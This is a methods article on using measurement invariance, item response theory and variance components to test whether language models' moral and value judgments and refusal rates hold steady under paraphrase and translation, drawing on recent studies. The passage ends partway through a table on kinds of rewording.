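# Testing whether language models' value judgments survive rewording with measurement invariance methods

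## What measurement invariance means for a model's value judgments

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, under different conditions. Psychologists test for it before comparing countries, because a questionnaire that works differently in Polish and in Korean can make Poles and Koreans appear to differ when they don't. Language models raise the same problem. Researchers use models' answers to moral dilemmas, value questionnaires and dangerous requests to infer what the models value or will refuse to do, but those answers often change when only the wording changes.

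In an invented example, a pharmacist steals a drug from her employer for a patient who cannot pay. A model answers 7 when asked "How morally acceptable is this, from 0 to 10?" and 4 when asked "How morally right is this, from 0 to 10?" The two ratings alone are not enough to explain the difference. The second wording may bring out a harsher view of theft. Or the view may be the same and "right" may set a higher bar than "acceptable", in which case any respondent with that view would give a lower number to the second question.

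Real models show shifts of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten frontier models rate the courses of action in twenty moral dilemmas, varying the scale, its direction and the key word ("acceptable", "right" or "should"). In the median model configuration, chance variation between identical repeats explained about a tenth of the spread between versions. The choice of key word explained the largest share of the rest, about 45%. Yes/no questions moved answers much further. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action.

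Some small edits change the moral content of a question, and a good respondent's answer should then change too. One scenario in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the edited version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. A stable rating counts in a model's favour only when the edit preserves the moral content, and "rewording" here means such an edit.

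### Items, latent variables and the factor model

An item is one question, scenario or request that a researcher puts to a model and scores. A respondent is one test-taker, which can be a model, a model with fixed settings, or a model playing a persona. A condition is one version of the whole item set, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a different framing.

We can't observe a model's concern for harm directly. But if respondents who judge one harmful act severely also tend to judge others severely, a single unobserved quantity may explain the pattern. Psychologists call such a quantity a latent variable. The term need not imply that a model has an inner life. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct", the usual word for what a test aims to measure, to mean only a systematic pattern in a model's responses.

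The standard way to connect items to a latent variable is the factor model. For respondent *j* answering item *i*,

$$x_{ij} = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- *x* is the observed score, such as a rating of 7.
- *θ* (theta) is the respondent's standing on the latent variable, here readiness to break a moral rule for a good outcome.
- *λ* (lambda) is the loading: how strongly the item's score rises with the latent variable. An item with a loading near zero carries almost no information about it.
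- *ν* (nu) is the intercept: the expected score of a respondent whose latent standing is zero. A lenient wording has a high intercept.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the error, everything else that moves the answer, including chance variation between repeats.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-line form to argue against giving human tests to AI systems, and notes that the form is a simplification. For yes/no answers and coarse rating scales, statisticians replace the intercept with thresholds, the points on the latent variable where the response changes from one answer to the next.

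Two different changes could exactly explain the second rating in the pharmacist example. Suppose the item's loading is 2, its intercept is 5 and the model's latent standing is 1, so the model should answer 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. The second rating of 4 could arise because the latent standing fell to −0.5 while the intercept stayed at 5, or because the intercept fell to 2 while the latent standing stayed at 1.

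Using more items can help distinguish a real change in latent standing from an effect of wording. A fall of 1.5 in latent standing should lower the expected score on every item tied to that latent variable by 1.5 times the item's loading, whereas a harsher wording need not follow that pattern. But if the word "right" appeared throughout the questionnaire and happened to lower every intercept in proportion to the item's loading, the expected scores would be identical to those from a real change in standing, and no statistic could distinguish the two. Every invariance test therefore rests on an assumption that some part of the measurement stayed the same across conditions. Researchers often assume that a set of anchor items did not shift, and use those items to put the conditions on a common scale.

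### The formal definition

The psychologist William Meredith gave the general definition in 1993. In the form that Sühr and colleagues quote, it concerns groups of people. With conditions in place of groups, it reads

$$F(x \mid \theta, c) = F(x \mid \theta)$$

for every score *x*, every latent standing *θ* and every condition *c*. *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. In words: once the latent variable is known, knowing which version of the question the respondent saw adds nothing to a prediction of the answer.

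The definition allows answers to differ between conditions when the latent variable differs. If a model really were more permissive in French than in English, an invariant test would show it. Conversely, two conditions may give the same average score even though the items work differently in each, because a shift in the items has cancelled a shift in the latent variable. Counting how often answers change under rewording is therefore useful, but it does not test invariance.

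Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They argue that when it fails, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the groups. The same two explanations are possible when invariance fails between rewordings, so the failure shows that the two sets of scores are not interchangeable but does not explain why.

### What each level of invariance permits

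Researchers usually test the full definition in levels, each adding a requirement to the one before, and check how much worse the factor model fits at each level.

Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same latent variables in every condition. If the pharmacist item groups with other rule-breaking dilemmas in English but with items about respect for employers in Hindi, the two versions have different structures, and the same score would not mean the same thing in both. If configural invariance holds, a researcher can say that the same latent variables organise the answers in both versions, but cannot yet compare the levels of those variables.

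Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across conditions. Within one condition, the expected gap between two respondents on an item is *λ*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), because the intercept cancels. When loadings are equal, a gap of a given size between two models therefore reflects the same difference in *θ* in every condition. Researchers can also compare relationships across conditions, such as whether permissiveness rises as steeply with model size in the paraphrase as in the original. They still cannot compare the conditions' averages.

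Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and is usually needed for comparing averages. When an item has equal loadings in two conditions, the expected difference in its score is the difference in intercepts plus the loading times the difference in the latent variable's mean. The observed difference reflects the latent variable alone only if the intercepts are equal. A claim such as "these models are more utilitarian in Chinese" therefore needs scalar invariance, or at least enough items with equal loadings and intercepts.

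*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tested English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathic people find a technology. All three levels of invariance held acceptably among the human respondents, which gave reasonable grounds for comparing latent averages across the languages. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate men and women answering a psychological scale. The configural and metric levels held between the two groups, but support for the scalar level was limited, so a difference between the simulated men's and women's averages would be hard to interpret.

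Scalar invariance is weaker than Meredith's definition, which covers the whole distribution of answers. A model might have the same expected rating in two languages, but its ratings might vary much more in one of them. Psychologists use the term strict invariance when error variances are equal as well as loadings and intercepts. Strict invariance is needed to claim that a model's judgments are equally dependable in both languages, but not to compare latent averages.

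Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, where respondents with equal latent standing answer the item differently across groups or conditions. In the factor model, a changed intercept shifts the item by the same amount for everyone, while a changed loading shifts it more for some respondents than for others. A difference in overall scores is not DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* when comparing models from different developers. One developer's models may refuse more often overall without any item showing DIF. An item shows DIF when models with the same overall refusal level still differ on that item depending on who built them.

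### From factor analysis to cross-cultural surveys

Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904 to explain why schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. For decades, researchers who wanted to know whether two groups shared a factor structure had to analyse each group separately and compare the results largely by eye. In 1971 Karl Jöreskog showed how to fit one model to several populations at once while holding chosen parameters, such as the loadings, equal. In 1993 Meredith connected these equalities to the general definition of measurement invariance. In 1998 Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Hans Baumgartner set out the configural, metric and scalar levels as a practical sequence for cross-national consumer research, and researchers in other survey fields adopted it.

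Surveys of values have a mixed record on these tests. As *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) recounts, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods warned in 2016 that value measures in the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz had found metric invariance for a short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey. That supports comparing how values relate to age or education in different countries, but it does not by itself support ranking countries by their average values.

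Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that measures should not have to pass these tests, because the tests penalise exactly the measures on which countries differ most. When a country's average is near the end of a rating scale, its people's answers have little room to vary, so correlations between items shrink and loadings fall for that reason alone. Welzel and colleagues would instead judge a measure by whether it correlates with other national differences as expected. Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that such correlations already assume that the scores are comparable. That reply is logically right, but the warning about scale ends matters for models, whose answers to some safety tests are almost all at the top of the scale.

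### The instruments

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek designed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011 to measure what *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the relative strength of several moral concerns. It has 30 scored items, six for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations are to judging right and wrong, and in the second half they rate their agreement with moral statements, according to the test material in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). The foundations are related. In Norwegian survey data reported in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67,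 while correlations between the two groups are only 0.08 to 0.37. A second version of the questionnaire, which *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses as a coding scheme, has six foundations because it replaces fairness with equality and proportionality.

Schwartz's value questionnaires cover broader aims in life, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The 40-item form measures ten values, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave it to both people and models. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item form. Schwartz later refined the theory to 19 values. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) describes the values as arranged along two axes, one from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-transcendence to self-enhancement.

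Refusal benchmarks record how a model responds to dangerous requests. HarmBench contains 400 prompts: direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. HELM Safety combines several benchmarks and uses two other language models to grade each answer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two multilingual benchmarks, MultiJail with 3,150 prompts and XSafety with about 28,000, each covering ten languages. The latent variable is usually a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, though whether a single such tendency exists needs testing.

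### How far the application to models has got

Studies of refusals have done the most to test individual items. Zhang and colleagues estimated DIF between English and nine other languages for 61 model configurations, and Stewart and colleagues looked for it between developers. Both used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the probability of an answer from the respondent's position on a latent trait and the item's properties. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, the largest such analysis of safety tests so far. Translation also affects items that have a right answer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports significant DIF relative to English in 48% of the items it tested from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and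 in 32% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Given these results, there is no obvious reason to expect translation to affect moral questions less.

Researchers studying personality have mostly asked whether models resemble people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Florian Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality inventory. The models agreed with both statements and their opposites, and their answers lacked the five-part structure of human data, even where a conventional reliability statistic looked acceptable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested metric invariance between people and models imitating those same people. Both studies compare groups of respondents, so they do not establish whether one set of models gives comparable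 answers to two wordings.

Studies that vary the wording tend to measure how much answers change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday disputes from an online forum. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the noise floor, since repeating the identical prompt produced inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13% of disputes. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers shift even when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" are replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 13 models on personality questionnaires, crossing five equivalent versions each of the persona, the instructions, the items and the answer symbols. Such designs collect much of the data an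 invariance test would need, but the share of answers that change cannot show whether rewording altered an item's loading, its intercept or the model's standing on the latent trait.

The closest work on political values is *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026). It gave the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, to five models in English, Spanish and French, and added paraphrases and independent translations. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of models reversed relative to English, depending on the language and the axis, though some reversals involved models that were already close together. In a factor model with a single latent variable, a harsher translation lowers every model's expected score equally, and a weaker loading only narrows the gaps between them. Neither can reorder the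 models as long as the loadings keep their signs. The reversals therefore suggest that particular models shifted, that a second latent variable affected the scores, or that noise decided close cases. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, and Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri state that they ran no full latent-variable test.

As of early December 2026, no preprint appears to test models' moral judgments for configural, metric and scalar invariance across paraphrases, although a study published only in a journal could exist. One reason is probably that estimating loadings takes many respondents who differ from one another, and four or five models are far too few. Researchers also have not agreed on whether a model should count as one individual or a whole population, as Sühr and colleagues observe.

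## Choosing respondents, conditions and repeats

Researchers estimate loadings from the way items rise and fall together across respondents. In a factor model with one latent variable and independent errors, the covariance between two items is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The respondents have to differ on the latent variable. If they all have the same latent standing, the variance of *θ* is zero, and so is the covariance between items, whatever the loadings are. There also have to be many respondents, because small samples often produce correlations by chance. When two items are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of *n* respondents typically differs from zero by about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for five respondents, 0.14 for fifty and 0.07 for two hundred. Five models can therefore easily show a strong correlation by chance, and an invariance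 test has to detect a difference between two conditions, which is harder than detecting a correlation.

Scores on each item also have to vary between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all their models got the same score, since such items can't distinguish between models. In an invariance study, this routine step can remove evidence that rewording changes the responses. Suppose every model refuses a request in its original wording and half comply when it is paraphrased. The item has no estimable loading in the original condition, so it drops out of the factor model, although it may have shifted more than any other. Researchers should list such items separately.

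### What can serve as a respondent

When the respondents are different models, the latent variable is whatever makes some models score higher than others across the items, which may not be the trait the questionnaire was designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other subjects. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models that scored high on it were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. This description is incomplete, since six human-rated properties of the items explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component. A moral questionnaire given to the same models could measure this general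 tendency as well as any moral concern. The component describes differences between models, so a single model's answers need not follow the same pattern.

An easier way to get more respondents is to run each model at several settings. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 base models at up to four combinations of sampling settings each, which gave them 61 configurations. One of these settings was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The latent variable then mixes differences between models with the effects of the settings. If all the configurations come from one model, only the effects of the settings remain, and these need not resemble a value. For a one-word yes/no answer, a higher temperature pushes the probability of "yes" towards one half, raising it on items the model usually answers "no" and lowering it on items it usually answers "yes". A factor analysis could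 turn this pattern into a latent variable unrelated to morality.

The effect of temperature depends on the task. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that temperature alone can change the rate at which AI agents break a rule by up to 48 percentage points. But in *Knowing But Not Doing*, the mix of values that four models chose barely changed across three temperatures. On a task like that, configurations of one model that differ only in temperature give nearly identical answers and add little to the sample.

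Repeated samples of one model, with the same prompt and settings, differ only by sampling noise. If each item is sent in a separate conversation, an answer to item 1 isn't linked to any particular answer to item 2, so the true correlation between them is zero. If all items are sent in one conversation, the answers may correlate, but perhaps only because the model is staying consistent with what it has already written. Many answers don't vary at all. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), where models played patients filling in a symptom questionnaire, 30% of the combinations of item and condition gave the same score in all 50 runs. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists "models, prompts, or runs" together as possible respondents, but runs of the same model are the wrong choice for estimating loadings, though they are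 useful for measuring noise.

Personas can supply enough respondents, since one model can play thousands of people. But the latent variable then describes how the model represents people. If personas who care about loyalty also respect authority, the model has learned or fabricated an association between the two concerns, and the judgments it gives without a persona may show no such link. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanian survey data from organisational psychology. The simulated respondents reproduced the direction of the human relationships, but their answers were too coherent, varied too little and were too similar across models. Changing a persona's job role or education moved the answers roughly as much as those differences do among real people, but changing the gender added a small effect that was absent from the human data. Excess coherence would inflate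 loadings in every condition, so a questionnaire might pass an invariance test on personas because the model applies the same stereotype to every wording.

Different models are the best respondents for testing claims about what models value. Different settings can supplement them, and repeats can measure the noise in each respondent's answers. Personas are suited to testing whether a model simulates people consistently, which is a separate question.

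### Three ways a judgment can change

Suppose models A and B rate the acceptability of two acts on a scale from 1 to 7. With the original wording, A gives 6 and 4, and B gives 5 and 3. The table shows three possible results of a rewording.

| Result of the rewording | A's ratings | B's ratings | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 4.5 |
| Item 2 drops a point for both models | 6, 3 | 5, 2 | 4.0 |
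| Both of A's ratings drop a point | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 4.0 |
| Item 1 drops a point for A and rises a point for B | 5, 4 | 6, 3 | 4.5 |

The overall average falls by half a point whether item 2 shifts or model A changes. It stays the same when models A and B change in opposite directions, even though half the ratings are different.

Invariance tests do better, although they need many more models and items than this. When item 2 drops equally for every model, its intercept falls but the gaps between models stay the same. A test of equal loadings therefore misses the shift, while a test of equal intercepts can detect it. A drop in item 2 looks the same as a rise in item 1 combined with a general fall in acceptance, so other items have to serve as anchors to show which of the two shifted.

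When both of A's ratings drop, no invariance test should fail, because the items still work as before and only A's estimated latent standing is lower. This looks like a real change in A, but A may just favour low numbers under the new wording. Questionnaires often include items that point in opposite directions for this reason.

The opposite changes on item 1 are the hardest to detect. The item's average stays the same, so a test of equal intercepts will normally miss them. In the example, the more permissive model, A, dropped and the less permissive one, B, rose. If that pattern held across many models, item 1's loading would fall or even turn negative, and a test of equal loadings would detect it. If the rises and drops were unrelated to how permissive the models were, the loading would stay the same and only the error variance would grow. A test of strict invariance could detect that growth,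 but could not show whether models had changed in their own ways or had become noisier.

### Separating the changes with variance components

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, divides the variation in scores among its sources. For respondent *j*, item *i*, condition *c* and repeat *r*, the model is

$$x_{jicr} = \mu + R_j + I_i + C_c + (RI)_{ji} + (RC)_{jc} + (IC)_{ic} + (RIC)_{jic} + e_{jicr}$$

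Here *μ* is the overall average. *R*, *I* and *C* are the average effects of the respondent, the item and the condition. The terms in brackets are interactions, meaning effects that appear only in particular combinations, and *e* is the noise between identical repeats. The variance of each term is a variance component. Applied to the change from the original ratings to the new ones, the same arithmetic separates all three results:

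| Result of the rewording | Condition | Item × condition | Respondent × condition | Respondent × item × condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 drops for both models | −0.5 | ±0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of A's ratings drop | −0.5 | 0 | ±0.5 | 0 |
| Item 1 drops for A and rises for B | 0 | 0 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

The last result is split between two columns because, with two items, a one-point change in one item moves a model's average by half a point. In a 20-item questionnaire, the same change would move the average by only 0.05 points, and nearly all of the change would appear in the three-way interaction.

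This method needs far fewer respondents than factor analysis because it estimates a few variances instead of a loading for every item. But it treats all items as equally good indicators and cannot attribute a difference to a changed loading. It also still needs anchors, because a drop in every rating is counted in the condition effect whether the models or the wording became stricter.

Estimating the three-way interaction between respondent, item and condition requires repeats. With only one answer per combination, the interaction can't be separated from noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use a single residual term for both when analysing more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. This matters little if the aim is to find the main sources of variation in rankings. They found, for instance, that information about who had submitted a model accounted for about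 9% of the rank-relevant variance, more than the model's architecture did. In a study of rewording, however, the changes that averages miss would be mixed with noise in that term.

The components also show which conclusions are reliable. Only interactions that involve the respondent add error to a ranking of models, because an effect common to all models doesn't change their order. Condition and item effects also add error to claims about a model's absolute level, such as "this model rates lying at 2 out of 7". A set of paraphrases might therefore be good enough for ranking models but not for stating how permissive any of them is. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this distinction between relative and absolute reliability, with models and prompting strategies as the sources of error.

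### Choosing the conditions

*Knowledge without Wisdom* treats its three prompting strategies as a sample from a larger universe of strategies. This approach suits paraphrases well, because researchers want results that hold beyond the particular wordings they wrote. They are usually interested in specific languages and framings, so it makes more sense to estimate a separate effect for each of those.

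Five paraphrases is a small sample. If their effects follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the variance, and reducing it to a third of the variance takes around 20 paraphrases. Libert and colleagues used five, crossed with five levels of severity in three simulated deployments, such as an agent that detects a chemical leak and has instructions to wait for legal review. They drew 100 samples from each of nine models for every combination. At a single level of severity, changing the paraphrase moved the rate at which a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. An effect that large is real however many paraphrases were tested, but the typical effect across all possible paraphrases is much less certain. Success on one deployment also did not predict success on another, so a single stability score per model would have been misleading.

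Wherever possible, the same models should answer in every condition. This removes differences between models from the comparison, but it requires a repeated-measures analysis, because the standard multi-group test assumes that each group contains different, independent respondents. If models' scores in two wordings have equal variance and correlate at 0.9, treating them as independent would make the standard error of the average difference about three times too large, and real shifts would go unnoticed. The usual remedy is to fit both versions in one factor model, with a latent variable for each condition and a correlation between them. Each item's errors should also be free to correlate across conditions, since a language model that is unusually strict about one scenario will probably be strict about its paraphrase. A 30-item questionnaire then has 60 observed variables, which makes the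 shortage of respondents worse.

### Related models and small samples

A list of 50 models rarely contains 50 independent respondents. Developers release several sizes and versions of a model, and other people retrain, merge and compress them. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found that 1,000 leaderboard models included 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of family and size. Stewart and colleagues caution that models from one developer share training pipelines, which may have inflated the DIF they found between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

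Researchers disagree about how much this redundancy matters. Paquin and Jain consider it harmless for estimating items' difficulty from a thousand models, though not for statistics that count models. Hardy and colleagues warn that it inflates precision and biases the estimated structure towards the dominant families. Their warning is more relevant to invariance tests, which depend on the structure and on accurate standard errors. Paquin and Jain found that item difficulties from two random halves of their sample correlated at 0.992, but each half presumably contained relatives of the models in the other, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the items would behave with new families.

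A standard survey formula gives a sense of the cost. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and two members of a family correlate at *ρ*, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, fifty models in ten families of five give about as much information as 17 independent models. Analysts need to estimate this correlation, because models in the same family can differ a great deal. On the main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, where scores ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. To account for the correlation, analysts can add a family effect to the statistical model, resample whole families when computing uncertainty, or repeat the analysis with one model per family. Zhang and colleagues did a similar check by refitting their statistical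 model on the 16 base models alone.

Having too few models can make estimates unreliable even when the models are unrelated. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a normal distribution, as happens with clusters of related models.

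Preston Botter's *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026) lists eight open problems. Stewart and colleagues, with Botter as a co-author, cite three of them to justify keeping their own analysis simple. Problems 1 and 3 concern whether statistical models for graded scores recover the right values when some score categories are rare and the respondents share a lineage. Stewart and colleagues had 81 language models and 398 items, so they reduced a five-point safety score to pass or fail rather than estimate more thresholds from the same small sample. Problem 2 is that nobody has established how well researchers can estimate items separately for each group, choose anchors or calculate uncertainty when they test for DIF in small, dependent groups. Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which were OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11), and they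 describe this minimum as a pragmatic rule that has not been validated.

There is no agreed minimum number of respondents for invariance tests on language models. Guides to factor analysis in people often recommend one or two hundred respondents per group, and few studies of language models reach that number after accounting for models from the same family. With ten or twenty models, estimating variance components is more defensible. With more models, a researcher can simulate data with known shifts, using the same number of models and the same family structure as the study, and check how often the planned test detects the shifts.

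### Repeats and conversation history

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, when it should always pick its most probable next word. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) across the 20 runs. The figure was 5 to 12% at temperature zero and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the language model that assigned the labels. The share of requests with more than one label also grows with the number of runs, so these figures are comparable only between studies with the same number of repeats.

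Larsen recommends one answer at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That works for finding the most common label for each request, but it is less suitable for an invariance test, because a single answer at temperature zero can exaggerate the effect of a rewording. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the temperature-zero answer flips, while repeated sampling would show a change of two percentage points.

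With repeats, the noise can be subtracted. Libert and colleagues take the variance of the action rate between paraphrases and deduct the part expected from sampling alone,

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}} = \max\!\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}\right)$$

where *s*² is the observed variance, *p̄* the average rate and *n* the number of samples per paraphrase. At an average rate of 50%, ten samples per paraphrase would produce a spread of about 16 percentage points between paraphrases with no real difference, and a hundred samples a spread of 5.

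More repeats are not always the best use of a budget. When a researcher wants to know whether a rewording moved a particular model's average, the error variance that remains is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{RIC} + \sigma^2_e/n_r}{n_i}$$

with *n_i* items and *n_r* repeats. Suppose the three-way interaction has a variance of 0.4 and the noise a variance of 0.8. Twenty items with ten repeats take 200 answers per condition and leave an error variance of 0.024. Forty items with two repeats take 80 answers and leave 0.020. Two repeats are enough to separate the noise from the interaction, and beyond that new items usually help more, as long as they measure the same thing.

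Earlier conversation is also a source of variation. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters who answered Schwartz's value questionnaire after conversations on different topics. It measured rank-order stability (whether the characters kept their positions relative to each other) and ipsative stability (whether each character's values kept their order of importance). Rank-order stability was below the human level for every model, though these models are now old. More recent results depend on what is measured. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' in-character questionnaire answers barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers' ratings of strongly drawn personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* found that symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. Each item should start a new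 conversation unless the study is testing the effect of earlier conversation.

### Refusals and missing answers

When a model refuses to answer an item on a moral questionnaire, the missing rating can look like a change of view, whereas a benchmark of dangerous requests scores the refusal itself. Suppose a model rates two acts 6 and 4 under one wording, but under another it rates the first act 6 and refuses to rate the second. Its average over answered items rises from 5 to 6, although no rating has changed.

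Analysts often assume that answers are missing at random, which means that whether an answer is missing depends only on data they have observed. Zhang and colleagues made this assumption for the 0.7% of responses that were invalid, and at that rate it can do little harm. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), more answers were missing, and switching between Chinese and English changed which items were answered, with different changes for different models. Discarding respondents with missing answers would then leave a different set of models in each language.

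Discarding incomplete response sets can remove most of a sample. In a study by Plisiecki and colleagues, only about 7% of responses were unusable under neutral instructions, but just two of the 50 models gave a complete set for one questionnaire on coping with stress, and 30 items dropped out because those two models gave the same answers to them. Asking the models to answer as a typical human cut the unusable share to 3%, but the models were then answering as a persona, which is a different question.

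A better approach is to keep incomplete respondents and use an estimation method that works with whatever answers they gave. In simulations from *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), simple averages gave the wrong order when harder items were more often missing, while IRT recovered the true one. The paper acknowledges that generating the data from an IRT model favoured IRT. IRT also cannot correct the bias that arises when models decline precisely the questions to which they would give extreme ratings. To test whether this bias could change the conclusion, researchers can fill the gaps first with the lowest possible rating and then with the highest. They should also analyse whether a model answers as a yes/no outcome, with the same variance components, because a rewording that makes one model stop answering has changed its behaviour even if its remaining ratings are the same.

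## Writing rewordings that keep the question the same

A rewording must not change an item's moral content, so researchers need to check their rewordings before testing models on them.

### Building and screening the variants

Writing a rewording starts with listing what must stay fixed. For a dilemma, this usually means the people and their relationships; what each of them did, knew and intended; the consequences and how likely they are; and the judgment the question asks for. The requested judgment is easy to overlook, but a paraphrase that also swaps "acceptable" for "right" introduces the key-word effect that Huang found.

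In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete list of rules for paraphrasing test items. They study "protection mode", a tendency to attend first to a person or animal in little danger while a nearby object suffers damage. In one item, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model is asked which it would deal with first. Every paraphrase had to keep the living subject, the object, the setting, the numbers, the exposure time and the order of the two options. It could not add hazards, moral rules or a third option.

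A language model can then write the variants, preferably one that is not being tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash and left it out of the models they tested, because a model may respond differently to text in its own style. Varying the amount of rewriting also helps. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote paraphrases at five levels, aiming to change between 20% and 100% of the words in the phrases that expressed the ethical conflict.

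Next, human reviewers compare each variant with its original. They should answer separate questions about content (are the facts the same?), intent (does it ask for the same judgment and suggest the same motives?) and naturalness (would a native speaker write this?). They should work independently, without seeing the tested models' answers. The set should also include some deliberately faulty variants, such as one with a changed motive. If reviewers miss these, their approval of the other variants is weak evidence that the question stayed the same.

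Most audits cover only a sample, and when reviewers find no failures among *n* variants, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of their roughly 30,000 variants, and both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, so up to about 3% of the full set might not. The reviewers agreed much less about unintended changes. One found them in 19 variants and the other in 8, and their 75% agreement implies that they flagged only one variant in common, about as many as expected by chance. The audit is therefore decent evidence that the variants kept the core conflict, but weak evidence that they kept the tone and emphasis.

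Li and colleagues relied mainly on two language models to judge the paraphrases. The judges rejected 23 of 285, and the researchers read 50 themselves and found no change in meaning. One of the judges, GLM 5.3 Flash, was also one of the models tested, which isn't ideal because a model might miss the same distinction both when judging a paraphrase and when answering it.

Researchers should discard flawed paraphrases before looking at any answers from the tested models. Suppose 10 of 100 paraphrases change a model's verdict, and a researcher rereads only those 10 and discards four as flawed. The flip rate falls from 10% to 6 in 96, or about 6%. But if the researcher would also have discarded 40% of the other 90 after rereading them just as closely, the correct rate is 6 in 60, which is still 10%.

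### Keeping different kinds of change apart

Paraphrase is only one way of rewording an item, and each kind of change can alter the content in its own way.

| Change | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
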